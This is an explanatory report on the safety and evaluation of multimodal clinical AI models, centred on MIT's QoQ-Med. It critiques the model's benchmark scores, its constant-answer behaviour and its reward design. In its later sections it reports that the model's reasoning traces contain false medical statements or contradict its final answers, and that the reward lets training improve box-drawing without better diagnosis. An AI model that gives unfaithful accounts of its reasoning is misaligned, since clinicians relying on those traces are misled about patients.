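# Safety and assurance of clinical AI models that reason over medical images, ECGs and text

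## What these models do and how medical software is tested

A multimodal clinical model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of medical data, or modality, and answers in words. Modalities include X-rays, written records and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Older medical AI mostly does one narrow job, such as marking suspicious spots on a mammogram. A multimodal clinical model attempts a diagnosis, usually after writing a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that leads up to the answer. One example is QoQ-Med, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for images, ECGs and text.

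### One patient, three inputs

*Teaching Machines to See Medicine*, the MIT Media Lab's own account of QoQ-Med, describes a patient who arrives in an emergency room with chest pain. The doctor orders an ECG to check the heart's rhythm, a chest X-ray to examine the lungs, and blood tests for signs of a heart attack. If the written record included the blood results and noted that the patient was 61 and smoked, a model would receive an ECG, an image and text.

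To record an ECG, a nurse sticks ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest. The machine derives twelve voltages from them, usually over ten seconds. Each voltage is called a lead and shows the heart's electrical activity from one angle. Six leads measure this activity in the vertical plane that runs from side to side through the body. The other six, V1 to V6, use electrodes placed across the chest from the breastbone round to the left side.

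Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes on an ECG. A small bump, the P wave, appears as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers activate. The spike normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds, and a wider one suggests that the electrical signal is travelling slowly or by an unusual route. The line then runs roughly level for a moment (the ST segment) before a last bump, the T wave, appears as the lower chambers recover.

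In a patient with chest pain, doctors examine the ST segment closely. By a common rule, a rise of 0.1 millivolt above the baseline (one small square on standard ECG paper) is significant. The leads that show the rise indicate which part of the heart is short of blood, so a raised ST segment in V1 to V4 points to the front wall. Because the ECG records only ten seconds and the patient's condition can change quickly, a normal first recording does not rule out a heart attack, so emergency doctors repeat the ECG.

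### How the inputs reach a language model

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, each represented by a long list of numbers. An X-ray contains no words, so a separate network called an encoder has to convert it. The encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its contents. An ECG encoder does the same for stretches of signal. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 numbers, which the encoder condenses into a much shorter series. A small component called the projector then converts the encoder's output into the format that the language model uses for words.

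*ECG-LLM* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a model that receives only an ECG and a question. If x is the recording, f the encoder and g the projector, the language model receives z = g(f(x)). Training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, q, z)

Here q is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. A correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

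*QoQ-Med* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this layout to three kinds of input. It starts with a model that already handled images and text, adds an existing ECG encoder with a new projector, and places all the tokens in one sequence. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) joins the inputs by putting one placeholder for the signal and another for the image in the text, then inserting the converted tokens at those points. For the chest-pain patient, the language model would receive the words of the record, the tokens from the X-ray and the ECG, and the doctor's question in a single sequence.

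*Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no ECG encoder. It converts the recording itself into text by picking key points on each heartbeat and coding their heights and the time gaps between them. Every recording in PTB-XL, a large ECG collection, fits within 4,080 tokens. People can inspect the text, and different language models can use it without a new projector. The paper also points out that a diagnostic score depends on both how much information survived the conversion and how well the model used it. This applies to encoders too, so with either approach a poor score alone is not enough to tell which of the two failed.

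The model then writes its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. QoQ-Med produces a trace, then the coordinates of boxes around important regions of the image, then a short diagnosis. For this patient, the trace might mention a raised ST segment in V2 to V4, clear lungs and a history of smoking, and the diagnosis might be a heart attack affecting the front wall. A doctor can check the statement about the ST segment against the recording. Grounding is the link between such a statement and a feature present in the data.

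The training formula doesn't require the model to use the ECG. If the written record mentions crushing chest pain and a raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), a model can arrive at "heart attack" from the text alone, and the loss falls as much as if it had used the ECG. *ECG-LLM* avoids this by withholding the written record, so a correct answer has to come from the ECG or the question. QoQ-Med, by contrast, treats the image and the ECG as optional. If the X-ray is missing, the model skips it and still writes an answer.

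### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that a test detects, so if a model flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the test clears, so if the model clears 810 of the other 900, its specificity is also 90%.

Of the 180 people the model flagged, half are having a heart attack. This proportion is called the positive predictive value, or precision, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are having a heart attack, the same sensitivity and specificity give 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 8%. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes this problem in a real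 product, a model that warned people with diabetes of low blood sugar an hour ahead. It caught 77% of the episodes, but only 14% of its warnings were right, because low blood sugar occurred in about 4% of the hours.

Accuracy alone hides such problems. A model that called all 1,000 chest-pain patients healthy would be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity as 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). In the heart-attack example, with precision 0.5 and sensitivity 0.9, F1 is 0.64. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the diagnoses, so rare ones count as much as common ones. If the same model scored 0.10 on a torn aorta, a rare and deadly cause of chest pain, its macro-F1 over the two conditions would be 0.37. Macro-F1 does not account for harm, so a missed torn aorta counts the same as a missed harmless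 rash.

Another common figure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a model's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones across all cut-offs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Calibration measures whether the model's stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 20 of them turn out to have it. A model can rank patients perfectly and still report twice each patient's actual risk. A model that answers in words may give only a phrase such as "most likely", with no probability to check.

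All these figures come from particular groups of patients and may not hold for others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. The same review describes an Apple Watch algorithm for detecting seizures, which its developers stopped changing before they tested it. The algorithm detected every seizure both in hospital monitoring units and in daily life, but the share of its alarms that were correct was 68% in the units and 22% in daily life. The 22% figure is rough because only three people had seizures outside the units, but a drop is expected because daily life contains far more movement that resembles a seizure.

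### The order of evidence

Medical researchers broadly agree on a sequence of tests for clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a cardiology review, gives a typical version: tests on stored data, tests on patients from elsewhere, a silent trial, a small clinical study, a randomised trial, and monitoring for as long as the model is in use.

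A test on stored data checks whether the model gives the right answer on past cases that its developers held back from training. This is the cheapest and by far the most common test. But the held-back cases usually come from the same hospitals as the training cases, so a model can score well by learning quirks of those hospitals. The early-detection review cites a model that detected cognitive impairment from voice recordings with an accuracy of 0.96. When its developers made it suppress features specific to each recording centre, accuracy fell to 0.90, probably because some of the original score had come from recognising the centre.

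External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, to check whether it is still accurate there. Skipping this test can leave serious failures undetected. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and more than half of US hospitals adopted it. According to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

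External validation mostly uses stored data that someone has selected and cleaned. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data, but the people giving care do not see its output. This tests whether the model works on current patients, with data in whatever state the hospital's systems deliver it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90 and its specificity 69%. The team then ran it silently, without letting its predictions affect treatment, on new patients from August to December 2020. The AUC dropped to 0.50 and specificity to zero, because the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, so the researchers tried adding age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs, which raised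 the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC of the image-only model rose to 0.84, and a retrained version reached 0.92 in a second silent trial.

Clinicians never see the model's output in a silent trial, so finding out how they respond to it requires a small supervised study in live care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares this step to the first two phases of drug testing, which check safety before anyone measures benefit at scale. It emphasizes human factors, meaning how a tool affects its users and how they affect its performance. Accuracy figures would not show if a doctor who was about to call the heart team hesitated because the model described the ECG as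 normal, or if another stopped reading ECGs closely after a month of correct answers.

A successful live study does not establish whether the model made patients better off, because the ward that tried it may have had more staff or less severe cases. In a randomised trial, patients or clinics are randomly assigned to care with or without the model, so researchers can attribute a difference in deaths or time to treatment to the model with some confidence.

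Few medical AI products appear to have been tested in trials that mainly measure patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of them to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness, as their main measure. These counts are probably low, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries left out. Published research shows a similar pattern. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 survey of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 88.2% were preclinical and 2.4% were randomised trials.

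### What assurance means

In safety engineering, "assurance" means a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a stated use is safe enough, though some writers on health AI use the word for any process that checks a product. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain that developers usually present this argument in a document called the safety case, which covers a system used as intended in a defined environment. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). England's National Health Service has brought it into medicine through two standards for health software, which call for a safety case and a hazard log. The log lists each thing that could go wrong, its possible effect on patients, the controls against it and the remaining risk.

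For the chest-pain patient, the claim might be that doctors in one emergency department, using one version of a model alongside a complete twelve-lead ECG, will miss no more heart attacks than they do now. The hazards would include swapped electrodes, a missing X-ray and a confident description of a feature that is not there. Each hazard needs its own evidence. For example, a silent trial can show how often inputs go missing, but only a live study can show whether doctors notice a false description. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this kind of argument with simple compliance with set technical standards. Under simple compliance, a model could count as safe because it meets every standard and still miss heart attacks.

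Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written before launch goes out of date as hospitals change and staff adapt to the software. They also argue that leaving the final decision to a doctor is not a sufficient safeguard, because the doctor either forms an independent opinion, in which case the software adds little, or accepts the advice blindly. This second point may be too stark, since a doctor could decide first and use the model as a second check. But it does mean that assurance has to cover the doctor and the model together.

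Anyone who wants to build such a case for a multimodal clinical model has to answer four questions:

1. How much of the model's benchmark accuracy survives in a clinic, with different patients, different machines and missing inputs?
2. Is the reasoning trace faithful, in that it states what actually led the model to its answer, and what is it worth when someone has to account for a harmful decision?
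3. What is the legal status of a model that its makers released for research only, if a doctor then uses it on a patient?
4. What evidence should exist before the first trial in patients?

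## QoQ-Med: an open model for images, ECGs and text

QoQ-Med is a useful first case for asking how much benchmark accuracy carries over to the clinic, because its developers published a detailed breakdown of its scores. Dai and colleagues posted the paper on May 31, 2025, and presented it that December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The model comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B, with roughly 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main reported result is that a new training method improved diagnostic performance by 43%. But the appendix shows that on several datasets the models gave every patient the same answer, which can score surprisingly well.

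### Design and training data

QoQ-Med-7B starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Dai and colleagues added an ECG encoder, ECG-JEPA, which had been trained on unlabelled recordings to predict a numerical summary of hidden stretches from the visible ones. The projector linking this encoder to the language model was untrained, so the first stage of training used only ECGs to get the three working together. The second stage used all the data.

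The data come from CLIMB, a collection of 44 public datasets that the same group had assembled. According to MIT Media Lab, CLIMB draws on 37 medical institutions in 18 countries. QoQ-Med uses 2.61 million of its question-answer pairs. The paper's main text gives their source as 33 datasets, but its appendix lists only 30 datasets. About 70% of the pairs concern CT, MRI or ultrasound, and 27% concern flat images such as X-rays and skin photographs. ECGs make up 3%, or 78,900 recordings.

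Most of these datasets were collections of labelled images, so the researchers turned each label into a question. Every question includes the type of image, the task and the allowed answers. One example shows a chest X-ray and asks for the main finding from a list of five: no finding, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, consolidated lung or collapsed lung.

The model receives less of each scan than a radiologist would see. For both training and testing, the researchers cut 3D scans and videos to four evenly spaced frames, whereas a chest CT often has several hundred slices. A clot in a small lung artery may appear on only a few neighbouring slices, so four frames could easily miss it. The researchers also shrank images to at most 524,288 pixels, equivalent to 1,024 by 512. A digital mammogram can have more than ten million pixels, and some early breast cancers appear only as tiny specks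 of calcium.

### The reward

Both stages used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a formula gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. QoQ-Med's reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.2 × box overlap + 0.2 × auxiliary

Accuracy here is the F1 score between the model's diagnoses and the correct ones. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and fluid around the lung and the model outputs only pneumonia, precision is 1, sensitivity is 0.5 and the accuracy part is 0.67.

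Box overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the region that contains the disease, divided by the total area the two cover. Only the best-matching box counts, so drawing extra boxes doesn't lower this part of the score. The auxiliary part is mainly a format check. It gives full marks if the model draws a box for every diagnosis it names, wherever the box is.

A correct answer that has a box overlap of 0.3 and passes the format check gets a reward of 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.86. A wrong answer that has the same overlap and also passes the format check gets 0.26. No part of the formula measures whether the reasoning trace is true.

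### From GRPO to DRPO

The training method, Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO), modifies an earlier one called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO does without this network by comparing the answers to one question with each other. For answer i, it calculates an advantage:

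Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the mean reward for that question, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model writes five answers and one is correct, the rewards might be 0.86, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.26. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Another term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

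GRPO treats every question alike, so if a training batch contains 400 chest X-rays and 16 mammograms, the chest X-rays dominate. DRPO corrects for this by dividing each advantage by a number that is larger for common and easy domains, a domain being a type of data such as mammography:

T = √N × mean reward

N is the number of questions from that domain in the batch. If the 400 chest X-ray questions have a mean reward of 0.5, T is √400 × 0.5 = 10. If the 16 mammogram questions have a mean reward of 0.25, T is √16 × 0.25 = 1. If two answers have the same advantage, one about a mammogram then counts ten times as much as one about a chest X-ray.

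DRPO next repeats the correction inside each domain. An algorithm called k-means sorts the questions into clusters with similar patterns of rewards, usually two to five per domain, and each cluster gets its own T. Suppose 12 of the mammograms form an easier cluster with a mean reward of 0.3 and the other four form a harder one with a mean of 0.1. The two values of T are about 1.04 and 0.2, so the harder questions count about five times as much as the easier ones. The full formula is:

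scaled advantage = m × A / (T for the domain × T for the cluster)

The factor m shrinks the advantages of a few extreme answers that would otherwise dominate the update. Finally, DRPO rescales the whole batch so that its standard deviation is 1 again.

DRPO keeps common data from dominating rare data with little extra computation. It seems to do more than correct for unequal amounts of data, because it still did better when Dai and colleagues compared the two methods on a training mix with equal shares of every dataset. One possible weakness is that DRPO would also give extra weight to questions with wrong labels or unreadable scans, since these can lower the mean reward just as hard questions do.

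### The reported scores

Dai and colleagues tested the models on eight types of medical image and averaged the results. The first five rows show 7B models with the same starting point.

| Training method | Mean accuracy | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (copying correct answers) | 62.5% | 0.159 |
| PPO | 66.5% | 0.234 |
| GRPO | 61.3% | 0.200 |
| DRPO, domain scaling only | 67.9% | 0.259 |
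| DRPO, full version (QoQ-Med-7B) | 68.6% | 0.286 |
| DRPO, full version (QoQ-Med-32B) | 70.7% | 0.316 |

The 43% improvement is the rise in macro-F1 from 0.200 with GRPO to 0.286 with DRPO. The eight separate scores for QoQ-Med-7B average 0.298, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The improvement over PPO, which did better than GRPO, is 22% in macro-F1 and only 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. The full version of DRPO has the best F1 in six of the eight image types. The paper says seven, which is true only if partial versions of DRPO count. On tissue slides, the full version scores 0.303, well below GRPO's 0.404.

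QoQ-Med also had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4o (0.364) and o4-mini (0.394), two general-purpose OpenAI models that are now well out of date. QoQ-Med appears far ahead on accuracy, but the paper measures accuracy in an unusual way, so the comparison may not be like for like.

The paper calls its measure "balanced accuracy", a term that normally means the average of sensitivity and specificity. Its formula instead treats every diagnosis on the list as a separate yes-or-no question and counts each correct "no" as a success. Suppose a question offers five grades of diabetic eye disease and the model picks the wrong one. It has made two mistakes, because it said yes to a wrong grade and no to the right one. The other three grades count as correct, so a wrong answer is 60% accurate. When each question has one right answer, the relationship is:

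reported accuracy = 1 − 2 × (1 − a) / K

where a is the share of patients the model got right and K is the number of options. With five equally common grades, a model that always picks the same one is right for 20% of patients and has a reported accuracy of 68%. This is exactly what the GRPO model scored on APTOS 2019, a set of eye photographs.

On COVID-BLUES, a lung ultrasound dataset, all seven models with a published breakdown by dataset have zero sensitivity and 100% specificity, which means no answer matched either of the two allowed labels. A mismatch in wording may have been the cause. The reported accuracy is still 50%.

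So a mean accuracy of 68.6% does not mean that QoQ-Med-7B diagnosed about 69% of patients correctly. For the 32B model, the average sensitivity across diagnoses was 40%. The commercial models' figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The paper lists o4-mini's accuracy on chest X-rays as 19.8%, but under this formula even a model that was always wrong should score higher, unless it named most of the possible diagnoses each time. Dai and colleagues may have scored the commercial models differently.

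The evidence on ECGs is more limited. The paper presents the result as a bar chart, in which DRPO has the highest accuracy among the methods that, like GRPO, don't use a second network. The text doesn't give the accuracy as a number, and the appendix breaks down only the image results. The test also uses just seven broad categories, including "normal", "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and "other", so it doesn't require the model to identify which part of the heart is affected.

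One of the seven categories may be mislabelled. The paper spells out the code STTC as "Sinus Tachycardia/Bradycardia/Conduction", but in PTB-XL, one of the four ECG datasets, it stands for changes in the ST segment and T wave. Doctors look for these changes in patients with chest pain. If the training questions used the wrong wording, the model would have learned to call them a heart rate problem.

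### The same answer for every patient

CMMD is a set of mammograms with two possible answers, benign and malignant. The 32B model's accuracy on it was 88.9%, but its sensitivity and specificity were both 50%. A model with no ability to read mammograms could get the same scores by giving every patient the more common diagnosis. If eight of every nine patients in the test had that diagnosis, such a model would be right 88.9% of the time. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero for the more common diagnosis, and the reverse for the other, so both would average 50%. Its F1 scores for the two diagnoses would be 0.941 and zero, which average 0.471, in line with the 0.4706 that the paper reports.

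The GRPO model's accuracy on the same set was 11.1%, with a macro-F1 of 0.10, which is what a model would score by giving every patient the rarer diagnosis. Neither model distinguished cancer from harmless tissue, yet one had eight times the accuracy of the other. A model that always answered "benign" would miss every cancer, and one that always answered "malignant" would alarm every healthy patient.

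This one dataset accounts for most of DRPO's apparent success in mammography. The appendix doesn't break down the full 7B model's scores by dataset, but it does so for the version that scales by domain only. That version's mammography accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 46.6% for GRPO. Each figure is an average of three datasets:

| Dataset | GRPO | DRPO, domain scaling only | Contribution to the gain |
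|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 60.8% | 66.9% | 2.0 points |
| VinDr-Mammo | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0 |
| CMMD | 11.1% | 88.9% | 25.9 points |
| Average | 46.6% | 74.6% | 28.0 points |

CMMD accounts for 93% of the gain and about half of the 6.6-point gain in mean accuracy across all eight image types. Accuracy on KiTS23, a kidney tumour dataset, similarly rose from 38.5% to 61.5%. A model would get the first score by always giving the rarer answer and the second by always giving the more common one. Together, the switches from the rarer to the more common answer on these two datasets account for 58% of the overall gain in accuracy. They account for less of the gain in macro-F1, about 31%, because macro-F1 is lower when a model ignores a diagnosis.

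DRPO would have trouble correcting a model that always gives the same answer. If all five answers to a question name the same diagnosis, they all get the same accuracy score. Any difference in reward then comes from the boxes and formatting, and the advantage magnifies that difference by dividing it by a small standard deviation. The model can keep getting better at drawing boxes without learning anything about the diagnosis. Multiplying these advantages by a larger weight doesn't help, since they contain no information about which diagnosis is right.

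Brain haemorrhage on CT is a simpler case. All seven models with a breakdown of results have accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of 50%, and a macro-F1 of 0.333. If half the slices show bleeding and a model always gives the same answer, its F1 is 0.667 for one diagnosis and zero for the other, which averages to 0.333. This is awkward because MIT Media Lab's article uses brain haemorrhage to showcase QoQ-Med. It imagines the model pointing out a bright white area in the left frontal lobe and drawing a box around it for the doctor to check.

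The 32B model's scores on all five CT datasets, including two on blood clots in the lungs, are consistent with it giving the same answer every time. The full 7B model may have done slightly better, since its average accuracy on CT was 58.0%, compared with 57.1% for the 32B model.

QoQ-Med clearly reads some images. The 32B model was 97.6% accurate at judging whether brain MRI scans showed a tumour, with sensitivity and specificity both at 97.9%, which it could not have achieved by always giving the same answer. But the published fractions fit a test set of only 41 scans, of which the model got 40 right, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 87% to almost 100%. On a harder set with four options (three types of tumour or none), average sensitivity was 67%.

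### X-ray, ECG and record together

None of these tests gives the model more than one kind of medical data about the same patient. To test the model on combined data, Dai and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from a Boston hospital, and chose cases with a chest X-ray, a twelve-lead ECG and a written record. They trained versions of the model on different combinations of these inputs. The two tasks were to predict whether the patient would die or go into hospice care within 48 hours of admission, and to predict the length of stay, in four bands from "0–4 days" to "more than 12 days".

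| Inputs (all with DRPO) | 48-hour mortality: accuracy | F1 | Length of stay: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 56.3% | 0.583 | 64.5% | 0.195 |
| Record and ECG | 60.2% | 0.528 | 63.9% | 0.204 |
| Record and X-ray | 59.6% | 0.586 | 66.9% | 0.223 |
| All three | 64.2% | 0.597 | 66.3% | 0.283 |

For mortality, adding both the X-ray and the ECG raised accuracy by 7.9 points, which is the paper's best evidence that the model combines different kinds of data. But F1 barely rose, and adding only the ECG lowered it. For length of stay, accuracy hardly changed and was slightly higher without the ECG, despite the paper's claim that the full set of inputs beats every smaller combination. The record-only scores for length of stay are very close to those of a model that answers "0–4 days" for everyone. Macro-F1 improved more, from 0.195 to 0.283, so the extra inputs may have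 helped the model recognize some longer stays. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The mortality task has a more basic problem. The written record includes vital signs, treatments and medications from the first 48 hours after admission, and the outcome is death or hospice care in the same 48 hours. For a patient who died at hour 40, the record could include the drugs given during a failed resuscitation at hour 39, information that a doctor who wants a warning at hour 2 doesn't have.

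The test patients were also unusual. Under the paper's formulas, the record-only model's accuracy and F1 are possible only if at least 30% of them died or went into hospice care within 48 hours. That share is far lower in a typical hospital, so the scores in the table are little help in estimating how many false alarms a ward would get.

Other work on the same database found less benefit from extra inputs. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day mortality prediction* reports this result for intensive-care patients, using data from the first six hours of their stay. The two results can both be right, because that study used the measurements an ECG machine prints out, such as heart rate and QRS duration, whereas QoQ-Med receives the signal itself. The study also points out that its ECG data showed whether anyone had ordered an ECG. A model can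 use this as a clue to how worried the doctors were, without reading the recording. The QoQ-Med test avoids this problem by including only patients with all three inputs, but this leaves out patients with a missing ECG or X-ray, who are common in emergency care.

### From test questions to patients

Even where QoQ-Med's scores reflect real skill, there are several reasons to expect it to do worse in a clinic. One is that the tests give it a list of answers that includes the right one, while a doctor seeing a patient with chest pain has no such list. The 14 options for the largest chest X-ray sets don't include a torn aorta, so the closest available answer for a patient who has one is a widened central chest. And if the options are three grades of diabetic eye disease, the model can assume that the patient has the disease, which is often what a doctor needs to find out.

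The mix of patients also differs from clinical practice. The APTOS scores are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of patients in each of the five grades, and the haemorrhage scores are consistent with one where half the slices show bleeding. Most people who attend eye screening have no disease, and most emergency head scans show no bleeding, so a smaller share of the model's positive results would be correct in those settings.

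The tests also use data from the same sources as the training. QoQ-Med's train-test splits come from CLIMB, which mostly kept those of the original datasets. The model can therefore benefit from learning the quirks of particular hospitals, and the overlap could be closer in some datasets. For example, LC25000 contains 25,000 images of lung and colon tissue, which its makers produced by rotating and flipping 1,250 originals. Unless the split keeps all the copies of an original together, the test set will contain near-duplicates of training images. The domain-only version of DRPO was 92% accurate on this dataset, among its best results.

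Because all the datasets are public, Alibaba may also have trained Qwen2.5-VL on some of the test images before the MIT group began training. Nobody outside Alibaba can easily rule this out. External validation on private data would address both this problem and that of the shared sources, but the paper doesn't include any.

Dai and colleagues also report removing information such as gender and race from the datasets to protect privacy. This is understandable but makes it harder to check whether the model works equally well for everyone.

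### The case for open release, and later models

Dai and colleagues released the weights, the training code and the model's reasoning traces so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work. They hope in particular for progress on ECGs and ultrasound, which have had less attention than X-rays. MIT Media Lab argues more broadly for access, giving the example of a rural doctor who rarely sees a certain tropical disease and could get help from a model that has learned from cases worldwide. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who built the open medical model MedGPT-oss, add that hospitals often need to run a model on their own computers to protect patients' privacy, which they can't do with a closed commercial one.

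The research argument seems the strongest of these. Outsiders can spot the constant answers only because Dai and colleagues published scores for each dataset. Outsiders can also use the weights to run tests that the paper left out. The arguments about rural doctors and hospital computers depend on the model being good enough to use, which these results don't establish. Dai and colleagues write that the model isn't suitable for clinical use before extensive real-world testing. They don't discuss the constant answers, and the only limitation they name in their conclusion is that training may need a lot of data because nothing directly supervises the reasoning.

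Independent tests of QoQ-Med appear scarce. *EyeVQA* (September 2026), a benchmark of eye images, compares 14 models, and *MedJev* (November 2026) compares its own model with 20 others of similar size, but neither includes QoQ-Med.

Other groups have released newer open models. *MedMO*'s training also combines boxes around diseased areas with reinforcement learning. According to *MedMO* (2026), its best version averaged 72.7% on a group of benchmarks that ask questions about medical images, compared with 66.1% for the next-best open model. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and Gevaert (2026) trained *OpenMedQ* on about 3.35 million samples from 14 datasets. They then trained its image encoder further on eight sets of medical images not used in its earlier training, and did the same with several older encoders. The *OpenMedQ* encoder's average macro-F1 was 0.757, compared with about 0.745 for the older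 medical encoders and 0.616 for an encoder with no earlier training, so medical pretraining clearly helped but the larger mix of data added little.

MedMO, OpenMedQ and MedGPT-oss work with images and text. QoQ-Med is still unusual among open models in also taking the raw ECG signal, but its paper provides less evidence for this input than for any other.

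## What QoQ-Med's reasoning traces can and cannot account for

On several datasets, QoQ-Med appears to have given every patient the same answer, yet it generated a separate reasoning trace for each one. Dai and colleagues present these traces as a remedy for "black box" AI, which gives a diagnosis without showing how it got there. They argue that doctors may not trust such systems, and that responsible use and regulatory compliance require transparency. A trace provides that transparency only if it is accurate about the patient and about how the model reached its answer, and the paper doesn't measure either kind of accuracy.

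### What the clinicians graded

Dai and colleagues asked clinicians to grade the statements in a sample of the traces. A statement has high relevance if it is critical and closely related to the final diagnosis, low relevance if it concerns relevant medical concepts but isn't needed, and no relevance if it doesn't help. They report in the main text that most of the content was highly relevant, but the appendix they refer to defines the grades without giving percentages.

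A relevant statement can be false. "A bright, round mass lies against the skull" is highly relevant to whether a patient has a brain tumour, even if there is no mass. The grade also does not show whether a statement affected the answer. A model could answer "tumour" because of a quirk of the scanner and then write several relevant sentences about masses.

### Three of the published traces

The appendix prints nine unedited traces from randomly selected cases. Six of them end in the correct answer, including two of the three below.

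The first case is a brain MRI with four possible answers: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The trace identifies the image as T2-weighted, a type of MRI on which fluid looks bright. It then describes a bright tumour that looks typical of a meningioma, a growth from the membranes around the brain. It also describes the tumour as dark on T1, a different type of MRI, despite having identified the image as T2. The model's final answer is "No Tumor", which is correct, so the benchmark counts the case as a success. A doctor who read only the trace would have ordered more tests for a patient with no tumour.

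The second is a CT slice of a brain without bleeding, and the model correctly answers "No Hemorrhage". But its trace reverses the appearance of blood, describing fresh bleeding as usually darker than brain tissue and older bleeding as whiter. On a CT scan without contrast dye, fresh clotted blood normally looks white, fades to the grey of brain tissue over the next few weeks, and later looks darker. Fresh bleeding looks darker only in exceptional cases, such as when the blood has not yet clotted. The mistake did no harm here because the model reported no unusual areas of either kind. In a patient with a suspected stroke it could be dangerous, since fresh bleeding rules out clot-dissolving drugs.

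It is also unclear whether the answer in this CT trace came from the description of the image. Each model with published scores on this haemorrhage dataset appears to have given the same answer for every slice. If the model that wrote the trace did too, then either it also described bleeding brains as uniformly grey, or its answer did not depend on the description.

The third case is a chest X-ray for which the correct answer is "Support Devices". The trace includes a pacemaker, which is a support device, but discounts it as normal in some patients. It also lists a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) as a likely finding, yet the model answers "No Findings". Answering with the pacemaker and the effusion would have scored 0.67 for accuracy instead of zero, even though the effusion was probably a mistake. The trace also records that the patient was lying down and that the centre of the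 chest looked enlarged, but it doesn't connect the two. X-rays taken lying down often make the heart and the centre of the chest look wider than they are.

Dai and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same X-ray in their main text and conclude that the model's intermediate reasoning often reflects clinically relevant patterns even when the answer is wrong. That conclusion is fair for the pacemaker, but their account omits the suspected effusion, which directly contradicts the answer.

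### Truth, agreement and faithfulness

A trace is true if its statements about the patient and medicine are correct. A radiologist can test this by checking each statement against the image without seeing the model's answer, so that a correct answer doesn't make the reasoning look better than it is.

*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this test. A language model turns a reference trace into a checklist of small claims about what the image shows, what is medically known, and how the evidence supports the answer. Each group's score is the share of its claims that the new trace addresses, multiplied by the share of those that it gets right. A trace that addresses 80% of the claims about the image and gets half of those right scores 0.4 for that group. The final score is the average of the three group scores. This is much cheaper than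 using a radiologist, but language models wrote both the reference traces and the checklists, so their mistakes can affect the score.

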